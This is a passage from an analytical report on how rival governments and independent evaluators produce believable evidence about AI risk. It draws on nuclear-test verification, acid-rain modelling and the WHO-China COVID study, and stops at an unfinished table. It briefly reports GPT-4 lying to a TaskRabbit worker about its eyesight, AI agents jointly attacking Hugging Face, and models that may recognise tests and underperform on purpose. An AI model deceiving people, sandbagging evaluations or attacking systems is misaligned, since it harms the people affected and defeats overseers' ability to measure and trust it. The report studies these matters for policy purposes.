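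It is harder to tell whether officials believe independent evaluators. NPR reported that METR's November findings prompted calls for new rules on AI that builds AI, and linked to a post by Alex Bores. But Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act the year before, so the findings gave him an argument for a view he already held. By October the White House had also sponsored an accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. This was a notable step for an administration that had played down AI risk, but it followed both the July attack and METR's August report on the attack, and either could have prompted it.

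It is hard to find a prominent sceptic who changed position because of one evaluator's report, and easier to find people who dismiss evaluators. Gyges finds the idea of METR as a check on Anthropic so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House science committee warned NIST about the quality of outside AI safety research, which they thought often cited itself and had not faced enough criticism from experts in other fields. They objected to the whole research community, so another report from it would not have answered their objection.

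American doctors trusted a drug trial more when a public agency had funded it than when a company had, so independence can make people more likely to believe a finding. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment about AI, in which some readers are told a finding came from METR and others that it came from OpenAI.

### Results that need less trust

An evaluator can publish enough for its critics to check its work. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The group that ran the exercise, which later became METR, published further details. Citing these, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had carried out the model's instructions by hand. The model did invent the lie about its eyesight. Readers could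 see which part of the story was accurate without deciding whether to trust OpenAI, METR or Mitchell.

A few striking transcripts show little about how often a model behaves that way. A random sample is better evidence, provided someone other than the developer draws it. If 300 randomly drawn transcripts contain no attempt to deceive, and reviewers would have recognised one, readers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the transcripts contain such an attempt.

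Publishing the testing software also helps. METR (2026) released Hawk, its system for running large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. A laboratory in another country can use such tools to repeat a test on an open-weight model without asking METR for anything. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of Anthropic's programme that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

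Specifying a test in advance prevents researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register the outcome they would measure, 2 of 25 reported one. Registration probably explains much of the fall, though better ordinary care may explain part of it by leaving new treatments less to improve. An evaluator could likewise publish what it will test and which scores would count as dangerous before it enters an AI lab.

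Critics and believers can also design a test together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After eight weeks the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%, hardly closer than at the start. But the groups agreed that the question whose answer would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

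That is discouraging for anyone hoping a single test will end the argument. Still, the sceptics said, before they knew the result, that an evaluator's finding would shift their views. A mixed team could do the same for the July transcripts by first agreeing on what would distinguish a model that wanted to help its peers from one repeating what other agents had written.

### Why dangerous findings come out incomplete

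Publishing evidence also carries risks. A transcript of a model planning the release of a pathogen could help someone release one, just as details of unpatched software flaws help attackers. CAISI's private test questions would lose their value if it published them.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge, because the same facts can show a danger and help a competitor. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The best evidence that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research may be a list of what the AI discovered, which is also what a rival would most like to read. A company could also cite commercial secrecy to hide something embarrassing. Reuters reports that arguments over information that is both evidence of danger and useful to competitors have already led to redactions.

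The conflict may get worse as models improve. METR assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. By November, when the subject was how fast AI was improving AI, Anthropic was removing most of the best evidence.

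A second evaluator with a different outlook could read what the first had to leave out. For example, Anthropic could let two sceptics, one chosen by METR and one by METR's critics, see the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules. Each would publish only whether METR's conclusion followed from that evidence. Rivals would learn almost nothing, and readers would no longer have to rely on METR alone. But each extra reviewer might leak the evidence, and the developer could still choose what all of them see.

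## What happened when rival states produced technical evidence together?

Even if an evaluator satisfies readers in Washington, those in Beijing may still see it as American. Rival governments can try to address this with joint evidence, meaning findings that parties with conflicting interests produce under a shared procedure. They have done so for nuclear tests, acid rain and the origins of COVID-19, with very different results. Those results depended heavily on who collected the data, who could block the conclusions and whether both sides saw the raw records.

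### Geneva, 1958

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on nuclear tests and needed a way to detect violations. Open-air tests spread radioactive debris, but a deep underground test can be detected from afar only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed.

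Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva that July and August. They planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station, while an earthquake should lower it at some of them.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining over the size of the network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion (1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan.

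The agreement rested on very little evidence. The only underground nuclear explosion the experts could study was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test. Jacobson and Stein (1966) note in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that American scientists supplied by far the largest share of the technical data in the test ban talks, so the Soviet side relied heavily on its adversary's records. The experts also left open who could order an inspection when the instruments could not identify a suspicious event. The West wanted inspections of all such events, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto in each case.

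### New data, old suspicions

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada. The strongest signals were about 60% of what scientists had expected based on the Rainier test. American seismologists concluded that the Geneva system's threshold was about 20 kilotons, not five.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a meeting of American officials that December. Their chief negotiator, James Wadsworth, predicted that the Soviets would be suspicious of the data at first but would probably accept it if approached properly. The officials decided to show it to the Soviet delegation before telling the press.

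This courtesy didn't help much. In January 1959 Christian Herter, the Under Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviets were "very suspicious of our motives", in a letter circulated with Smith's *Note From Smith to Gray*. Soviet delegates refused for months to study the data. The Harvard Crimson (1959) reported that they called the data an attempt to sabotage the conference. The newspaper itself thought the way the Americans released the data looked deliberately misleading.

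The suspicion was reasonable, because the US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a test ban and could use the new data to argue against one. But their motive for using the data was not evidence that the seismographs were wrong.

Herter proposed more underground explosions, which the two countries would conduct together. The Soviets could supply the bombs themselves if they feared that the Americans would use the explosions to develop weapons. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested something similar in *Letter From McCone to Herter*, with both sides sharing all the data. The two governments first tried this nearly thirty years later.

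### One set of records, two answers

In November 1959 Soviet scientists finally met with American and British colleagues to examine the Nevada data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* draws on the verbatim records of those meetings. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, because the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves in that zone. The Americans kept every reading. For the 22-kiloton Blanca test, the Soviet average was magnitude 5.1 and the American average was 4.8.

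| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude (M) of an explosion of Y kilotons | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year above that magnitude | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000 such earthquakes. More earthquakes make a small bomb harder to pick out, so each team's choices supported its own government's position. Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality. He also found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to disagree.

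The American physicist Hans Bethe wanted a test ban, but he presented the theory that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity. Because this went against his own preference, it should have carried extra weight. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet scientists eventually admitted that the theory was valid, but argued that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The group couldn't agree on a joint statement, so it attached separate American, British and Soviet views to its report.

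A formula that seismologists published in 1981 for the Nevada site gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two teams' answers. But the Soviet optimism proved more accurate on the practical question of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the number was clearly about zero, partly because methods had improved.

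Jacobson and Stein thought the governments had given the 1959 group "an obviously impossible task". Seismologists could estimate how many explosions a network would miss, but it was a political question how many a country could tolerate missing, and Eisenhower's administration was divided on it. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

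### Did Soviet tests break the limit?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic magnitude, using a relationship based largely on explosions in Nevada. But the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much more seismic energy than the cold, old rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

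Richards and Zavales' account includes two later formulas relating magnitude to yield, one for Kazakhstan and one for Nevada. A legal 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula would convert to about 470 kilotons. Analysts who corrected too little for the geology would therefore find violations that had not happened.

In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. That year, Evernden and Marsh argued that overestimates of yield had led to incorrect claims of cheating. About ten of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests over it. If a country tests close to a limit, ordinary measurement error will push some estimates past it.

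Private scientists got access before the governments did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Soviet crews set off chemical explosions of known size so that scientists could measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The stations clearly recorded a ten-ton explosion from 255 kilometres away. The Soviet authorities required the scientists to switch the stations off during nuclear tests, so the project could not measure a bomb, but it began to provide the local calibration needed to estimate Soviet yields, which were in dispute.

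### Two bombs and two sets of instruments

The Reagan administration did not trust distant seismic stations to measure Soviet nuclear tests accurately enough. It preferred CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. The method requires foreign staff at the test site.

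In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help settle the dispute. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the resulting plan for one nuclear explosion at each country's test site. Both sides would measure each explosion on the spot, so neither government would have to rely on the other's readings. The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 and the Kazakh test on 14 September.

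The Kazakh explosion was also a chance to check the seismic methods. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) reports recordings from four stations within 750 kilometres and estimates the yield at 118 kilotons, well below the limit. The estimate is based on Lg seismic waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and so mostly avoid the deeper rock that had distorted the older estimates.

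Soviet scientists then published the yields of some past tests. Ringdal (1989) compared four of them with Lg waves recorded in Norway and found excellent correspondence, though four points were far too few for a firm conclusion. The comparison also could not show whether the Soviets had reduced every published yield by the same proportion, because the figures would still have lined up with the Norwegian records. An on-site measurement by the other side can expose that kind of deception by establishing the true size of at least one explosion.

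Officials still took sides over the experiment's results. On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that the tests had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX, "our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988), though it could hardly have analysed the new measurements by then. Still, in 1990 the two governments signed a verification protocol that allowed both on-site measurement and seismic monitoring, and the 1974 treaty came into force. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for arms control probably mattered at least as much as the data, but the experiment had shown both governments that they could measure each other's bombs without revealing their own designs.

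### A shared model of acid rain

Sulphur dioxide from power stations drifts across borders and falls as acid rain, which kills fish and damages forests. Cutting it in Europe in the 1980s required communist and capitalist countries to cooperate. They came to use a model called RAINS, built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded the institute in 1972 so that scientists from East and West could work together.

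*Acid Rain*, a chapter in a Cornell University Press book, dates the model's development to 1984 and describes its three linked parts. The first estimated each country's emissions from its energy use and pollution controls. The second estimated where the wind would carry them:

acid falling on a place = sum over all countries of (emissions × share that lands there) + background

The third part estimated the damage. Negotiators could compare the acid falling on a place with its critical load, the most acid its soil or lakes can absorb without lasting harm. They could also choose an energy policy and a set of pollution controls and see the estimated effects.

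RAINS could also calculate the cheapest way to meet an environmental target. Suppose country A can remove sulphur for $400 a tonne, and 4% of its emissions land on a threatened forest. Country B can remove it for $200 a tonne, but only 1% of its emissions land there. Keeping one tonne off the forest costs $10,000 through cuts in A and $20,000 through cuts in B, so A should cut first even though its controls cost more per tonne of sulphur removed.

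In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol that required each of them to cut sulphur emissions by the same 30%. They reached it without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*. For the 1994 sulphur protocol, negotiators used the RAINS model to work out different cuts for different countries.

Governments had several reasons to accept the model. It came from IIASA, an institute that both blocs had founded, and it drew on a European monitoring programme with modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow. National experts could check the figures for their own countries. A government that doubted IIASA didn't have to take its word, as it would a mediator's, because it could change the assumptions and look at the result. When the collapse of communism made the old energy forecasts for eastern Europe useless, IIASA reran the model with new ones, and nobody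 had to treat the revision as an attack on the negotiations.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* asserts that countries could not have negotiated a later agreement on several pollutants without a model like RAINS. IIASA has an interest in saying so, because RAINS is its own product. Countries agreed to cut sulphur without such a model in the 1985 protocol, though at greater cost for the same benefit. The Cold War was also over by 1994. RAINS is therefore good evidence that scientists from rival blocs can build a tool together, but weaker evidence that such a tool can persuade governments that are still hostile.

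### The search for the origin of COVID-19

In May 2020 the World Health Organization's member states asked it to help identify the animal source of the virus that causes COVID-19. A team of 17 Chinese and 17 international experts worked in China from 14 January to 10 February 2021. In their report, published on 30 March, they concluded that the virus had probably passed from animals to people and that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely".

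The team was evenly balanced between Chinese and international members, but the Chinese side had more control over the evidence. According to a news report in China Digital Times' *World Health Organization’s Coronavirus Investigation Report Meets Widespread Condemnation*, Chinese scientists had gathered the data and the international members analysed what they received. One investigator said that China had refused to hand over raw data on early cases, according to the Inquirer's *Data withheld from team probing COVID-19 origins in China*.

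Not all the international members felt obstructed. JSChina's *WHO releases report on global tracing of COVID-19 origins* (2021), a Chinese account, quotes one of them, Thea Kølsen Fischer, saying in February that the experts' discussions had "only been based on data and documentation." This is compatible with the complaint about missing records, because an honest discussion of the available documents cannot make up for those the host has not supplied.

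Both halves of the team had to accept the wording of the report. That August its international leader, Peter Ben Embarek, said in a Danish documentary that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. He later complained that English-language coverage had mistranslated him. The report did recommend more research on frozen food as a source, a theory Beijing favoured.

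On the day the study was published, the head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said, "I do not believe that this assessment was extensive enough." The United States and 13 other countries complained of delays and missing data, and China accused its critics of "politicizing the issue", according to DW's *COVID* (2021). The 14 countries' statement said that the study had "lacked access to complete, original data and samples" (quoted in Fortune, 2021). Tedros's criticism is more telling than theirs because it reflected badly on a study his own organisation had convened.

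Some of the missing evidence appeared two years later. In March 2023 China's disease control agency uploaded genetic data from samples taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan in January 2020, then removed it a few days later. Scientists in several countries had already downloaded the data (UN News, 2023) and could analyse it without a Chinese co-author. They found signs that the market had sold raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. The WHO's new advisory group on the origins of pathogens concluded in its *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* that susceptible animals at the market may have infected people, but that the data did not settle the question.

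The 27-member advisory group published its full assessment in June 2025. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, but that they could not be certain without more data. MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025) reported that the WHO was still asking China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. Tedros also asked other governments to share their investigations. Global News reported that one member of the group had resigned and three had asked for their names to be taken off the report.

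China had reason to withhold its records whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident or an infection at the market. An accident would embarrass the government because it involves a state laboratory, and a market infection would do so because officials had failed to control the trade in live wild animals. If the probability of withholding the records were 0.9 after an accident and 0.8 after a market infection, their absence would favour the accident by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

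The joint study did not bring the two governments closer to agreement on the virus's origin. In April 2025 the White House put up a web page asserting that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. The same month, China's government published a white paper that rejected that theory, citing the joint study's conclusion.

### Conditions for credible joint evidence

| | Who collected the data | Who could block the conclusions | Raw data shared? | Afterwards |
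|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | Mostly the United States | Either side | Yes, but from one nuclear test | Agreement, then dispute within months |
| Working group, 1959 | The United States | Either side could block a joint text, but not the other's annex | Yes | Split by nationality |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Both, at both sites | Neither could alter the other's readings | Each side had its own | Both accepted a verification protocol |
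| RAINS | National governments and a shared network | Any government could refuse the treaty, but not stop others using the model | Largely | A common basis for bargaining |
| WHO-China study, 2021 | China | Either half of the team | Only in part | Beijing cites it, Washington rejects it |

Joint authorship was not enough to make evidence credible. The WHO-China study had the most evenly balanced team, but one side held the records and had a say in the wording. In the 1988 experiment, the two sides had to agree on hardly any wording, because each took home its own measurements.

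Sharing the raw data was not enough either. In 1959 both teams had the same seismograms, but they had not agreed beforehand which readings to use or how to calculate magnitude. By the time they discussed those choices, everyone could see which answer each choice favoured. Scientists can test a method on an explosion of known size without being tempted to choose the method that gives the answer they want. The 1958 experts had also agreed on a system without agreeing how to revise it, so introducing the next set of data looked like bad faith, whereas RAINS users expected revisions.

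A government's willingness to share its files also depends on the question being studied. RAINS helped governments decide who should cut emissions in future, and the 1988 experiment tested a way of measuring future explosions. A host government has much less reason to share its files when it is asked to help establish whether it was to blame for a pandemic, as China was in the WHO-China study.

Three subjects are too few to show which condition mattered most, and politics may explain much of the pattern. East-West relations were improving at the time of the 1988 experiment and the 1994 sulphur protocol, while US-China relations were poor in 2021. Better procedures might not have made the 1959 talks succeed.

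### Measuring a bomb and assessing a model

Scientists can express an explosion's yield as one number and measure it in several independent ways, but a model's danger has no agreed unit. Governments that accept the same test score can therefore still disagree about what it means.

Explosions are also harder to hide than AI models. Seismic waves from Kazakhstan reached Norway whether or not Moscow approved, but a closed AI model running in a guarded data centre sends out no comparable signal. A visiting inspector who tests it through a screen must trust that the host has connected the right model. Unlike a bomb, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly.

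Current disputes over AI evidence resemble the 1959 arguments more than the 1988 measurements. In 1959, scientists argued over instruments, which readings to exclude and which scale to use. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models largely because they chose different tests. Sharing the scores would not resolve that disagreement, just as sharing seismograms did not resolve the one in 1959.

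The closest AI equivalent of the 1988 experiment would use models whose weights both governments can download. American and Chinese laboratories could each plant a hidden weakness in a copy of a model, describe it in a sealed file, and see whether the other side's tests found it. Like the chemical explosions in Kazakhstan, the hidden weaknesses would check the instruments against a known answer. The laboratories would have to repeat the exercise often, because AI models change within months, while the rock under a test site stays the same for decades. Neither government is likely to let the other test its most capable closed models this way.

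## Have joint assessments of AI risk been accepted across rival governments?

No joint assessment of AI risk is backed by both the US and Chinese governments. The United States has stopped supporting the two international reports that Chinese experts help to produce, and the testing network it helped to found left China out. The two governments have made more progress in direct talks, agreeing during 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents without first agreeing how dangerous AI is.

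### A report by nominated scientists

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared scientific assessment of AI. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, which both the United States and China attended. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second edition. More than 30 writers summarise existing research. They run no tests of their own and make no policy recommendations. Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and to senior scientists, companies and civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to accept.

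No government approves the text of the International AI Safety Report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each UN climate panel report line by line. This lets a government weaken a sentence, but makes the summary hard to disown later. The AI report avoided the kind of veto that shaped the WHO-China study of COVID-19, although a government that has only nominated a reviewer can ignore the result.

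Chinese scientists had a small part in writing the report. Of the 33 writers listed below Bengio, one worked at a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI, while at least ten worked at American universities or think tanks. Two of the senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Staff of the UK's AISI and of Bengio's institute in Montreal ran the secretariat. A Chinese official could therefore fairly describe the report as Western work done with Chinese advice.

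The United States withdrew its support for the International AI Safety Report after the 2025 edition. That edition listed both an American and a Chinese nominee, while the list in the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that the American government had declined to back the report, although its officials had commented on earlier drafts. The government gave no public reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it disputed the findings or objected to the exercise itself.

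### The UN panel and the American vote against it

The United States opposed the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The secretary-general chose 40 experts from an open call for candidates, and governments vote on the members but not on the findings. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel summarises existing research and must give the UN one report a year that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it.

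In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said governing AI was not the UN's business. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese experts.

The United States voted against the panel before it had published anything, so the vote is not evidence of how American officials judge AI risk research. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered the country out of dozens of international bodies, including the climate panel. A better procedure for weighing evidence would probably not have changed his administration's vote.

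Beijing's support does not prove that it trusts the science either. In September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has many allies in the General Assembly and would have more influence there than in a group convened by Britain or America.

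### Joint tests without China

The international network of government AI institutes produces new data. Its founding members, who first met in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which was not among them, had no single counterpart to send until several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, but rivalry would have made an invitation unlikely anyway.

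American, British and Singaporean staff led the first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, command of several languages and tendency to make things up when summarising a text. They found that small differences in how each institute set up the test could change the score. American and Soviet seismologists ran into the same problem in 1959, but these institutes belonged to friendly governments and no treaty depended on their results. A second exercise covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, and a third covered AI agents. No Chinese institute took part in any of the exercises.

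A Chinese laboratory could still repeat the first two exercises, because anyone can download the models. But repeating a test is a poor substitute for helping to design it. If Chinese researchers get a different score, each side will be defending its own method after seeing the result, as DeepSeek and CAISI are. The joint US-UK test of Kimi K3 had the same weakness, because two allies chose the tests.

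### Scientists without their governments

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together privately. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened them, and a non-profit organises them. Between October 2023 and July 2025, participants met near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. They discuss the research for a few days and sign a statement, but collect no data.

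In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai they asked governments to set red lines that others could verify.

Their signatures show that people with careers in rival countries can read the same research and reach the same conclusion. Yao also has standing in Beijing, and President Xi wrote him a public letter of praise in 2024. But the organisers invite people who already take catastrophic risk seriously, so the agreement is less surprising than it looks. It also does not independently confirm the International AI Safety Report, because Yao, Zhang and Russell advised on the 2026 edition, which was chaired by Bengio, who also sits on the UN panel.

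| Body | What it produces | Who decides the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summary of research | The writers | Nominee in 2025, declined to back the 2026 edition | Nominees for both editions |
| UN scientific panel | Summary of research | The 40 members | Voted against the appointments | Voted for them |
| Network of government institutes | New tests | Participating institutes | Founding member | Outside |
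| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Signed statements | The participants | No official role | No official role |

Only one of the four bodies produces new measurements, and it is the only one without Chinese participants. The two governments therefore have no test results that they produced together.

### What thirty countries add to a company's figure

A summary of research can only be as independent as the research, so the international reports inherit the doubts about developers' own results.

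For example, the writers finished the 2025 edition in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, and Bengio added a note saying that o3 had done far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. The report, which had nominees from some 30 countries, therefore opened with one company's figures for a model that the public could not yet use.

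The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, also cites security analyses by AI companies as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The first claim deserves a larger discount because a company that sells security may gain from it, whereas the second led companies to spend money and restrict their products.

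Reviewing a company's claim helps to a limited extent. The alarm-prone tester described earlier has an even chance of being honest, and its alarm raises a reader's estimate of danger from 10% to 16%. If an expert panel checks every alarm, passes all the honest ones and catches half of the dishonest ones, an alarm that survives the check has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and raises the estimate to 21% instead. Thirty more reviewers with the same documents would add almost nothing, because they would catch the same errors and miss the same omissions. Giving one reviewer access to the company's logs could help more than adding those thirty.

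Another difficulty is the choice of company reviewers. Bengio and colleagues list 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and none is Chinese. Industry review therefore let American developers, but not Chinese ones, correct what the draft said about their models. That gives Beijing a reasonable complaint, although the organisers may have invited Chinese companies that declined.

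Two features of the report reduce the problem. The 2025 edition put an asterisk beside each reference that came from an AI company, or from a preprint with at least half its authors at one, so readers could decide how much to discount it. The 2026 edition's contributors included both Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who have argued for years that people overrate AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity. A sentence that all three can accept is less likely to reflect one camp's assumptions.

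Summaries also go out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition described agents that could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. A government that wanted to know what had happened that week had to ask OpenAI or wait for METR's account.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Direct talks could in principle fill that gap. American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, then held no more for two years. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

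The two sides described the agreement differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), while Beijing confirmed only a dialogue. Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, but they took about four months to begin. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

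Because the AI talks are held within the trade talks, Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, also bargain over tariffs. Each therefore has reason to wonder whether the other's concern about AI is a bargaining position. But both men can reach their presidents, which a technical committee may not be able to do.

At that round Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A few days later, at the summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for such incidents and hold another exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost clause for clause, except that the American version refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese version to AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety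 channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the American term.

Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But researchers generally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to stay silent could argue that a break-in by ordinary AI agents was not a "super intelligence incident". A signed agreement could have defined the term, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

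On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most promising item for producing evidence that both governments would believe. Officials could agree on tests and settings before anyone knew the scores, and neither side would have to show the other a secret model.

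Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the next day that the two leaders agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This extends a 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

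The military agreement is a promise about conduct, which two governments can make even if they disagree completely about what AI models can do. Bessent did not mention testing practices among the results. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate AI session in November or of any exchange of testing methods. The public record therefore shows one session of the dialogue, in September, and promises of more.

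Relations were also strained that week by new American limits on AI chips and by the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

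### What would make an alert believable?

An incident channel is useful only if someone answers it and believes the message. Earlier crisis lines between the United States and China did badly on both counts. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Beijing did not accept the Americans' later explanation that they had used outdated maps. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon.

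The Belgrade embassy bombing is a good guide to what an AI alert would involve. If AI agents from an American laboratory escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington might tell Beijing that it was an accident. Beijing could believe that American software was responsible, because admitting this hurts Washington. It would have less reason to believe that nobody ordered the break-in, because that claim protects Washington and a government whose spies had just been caught would say the same.

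The numbers below are invented, but they show what would help. Beijing starts out thinking an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely.

| What Washington sends | Chance it would send this after an accident | Chance after a deliberate attack | Beijing's probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
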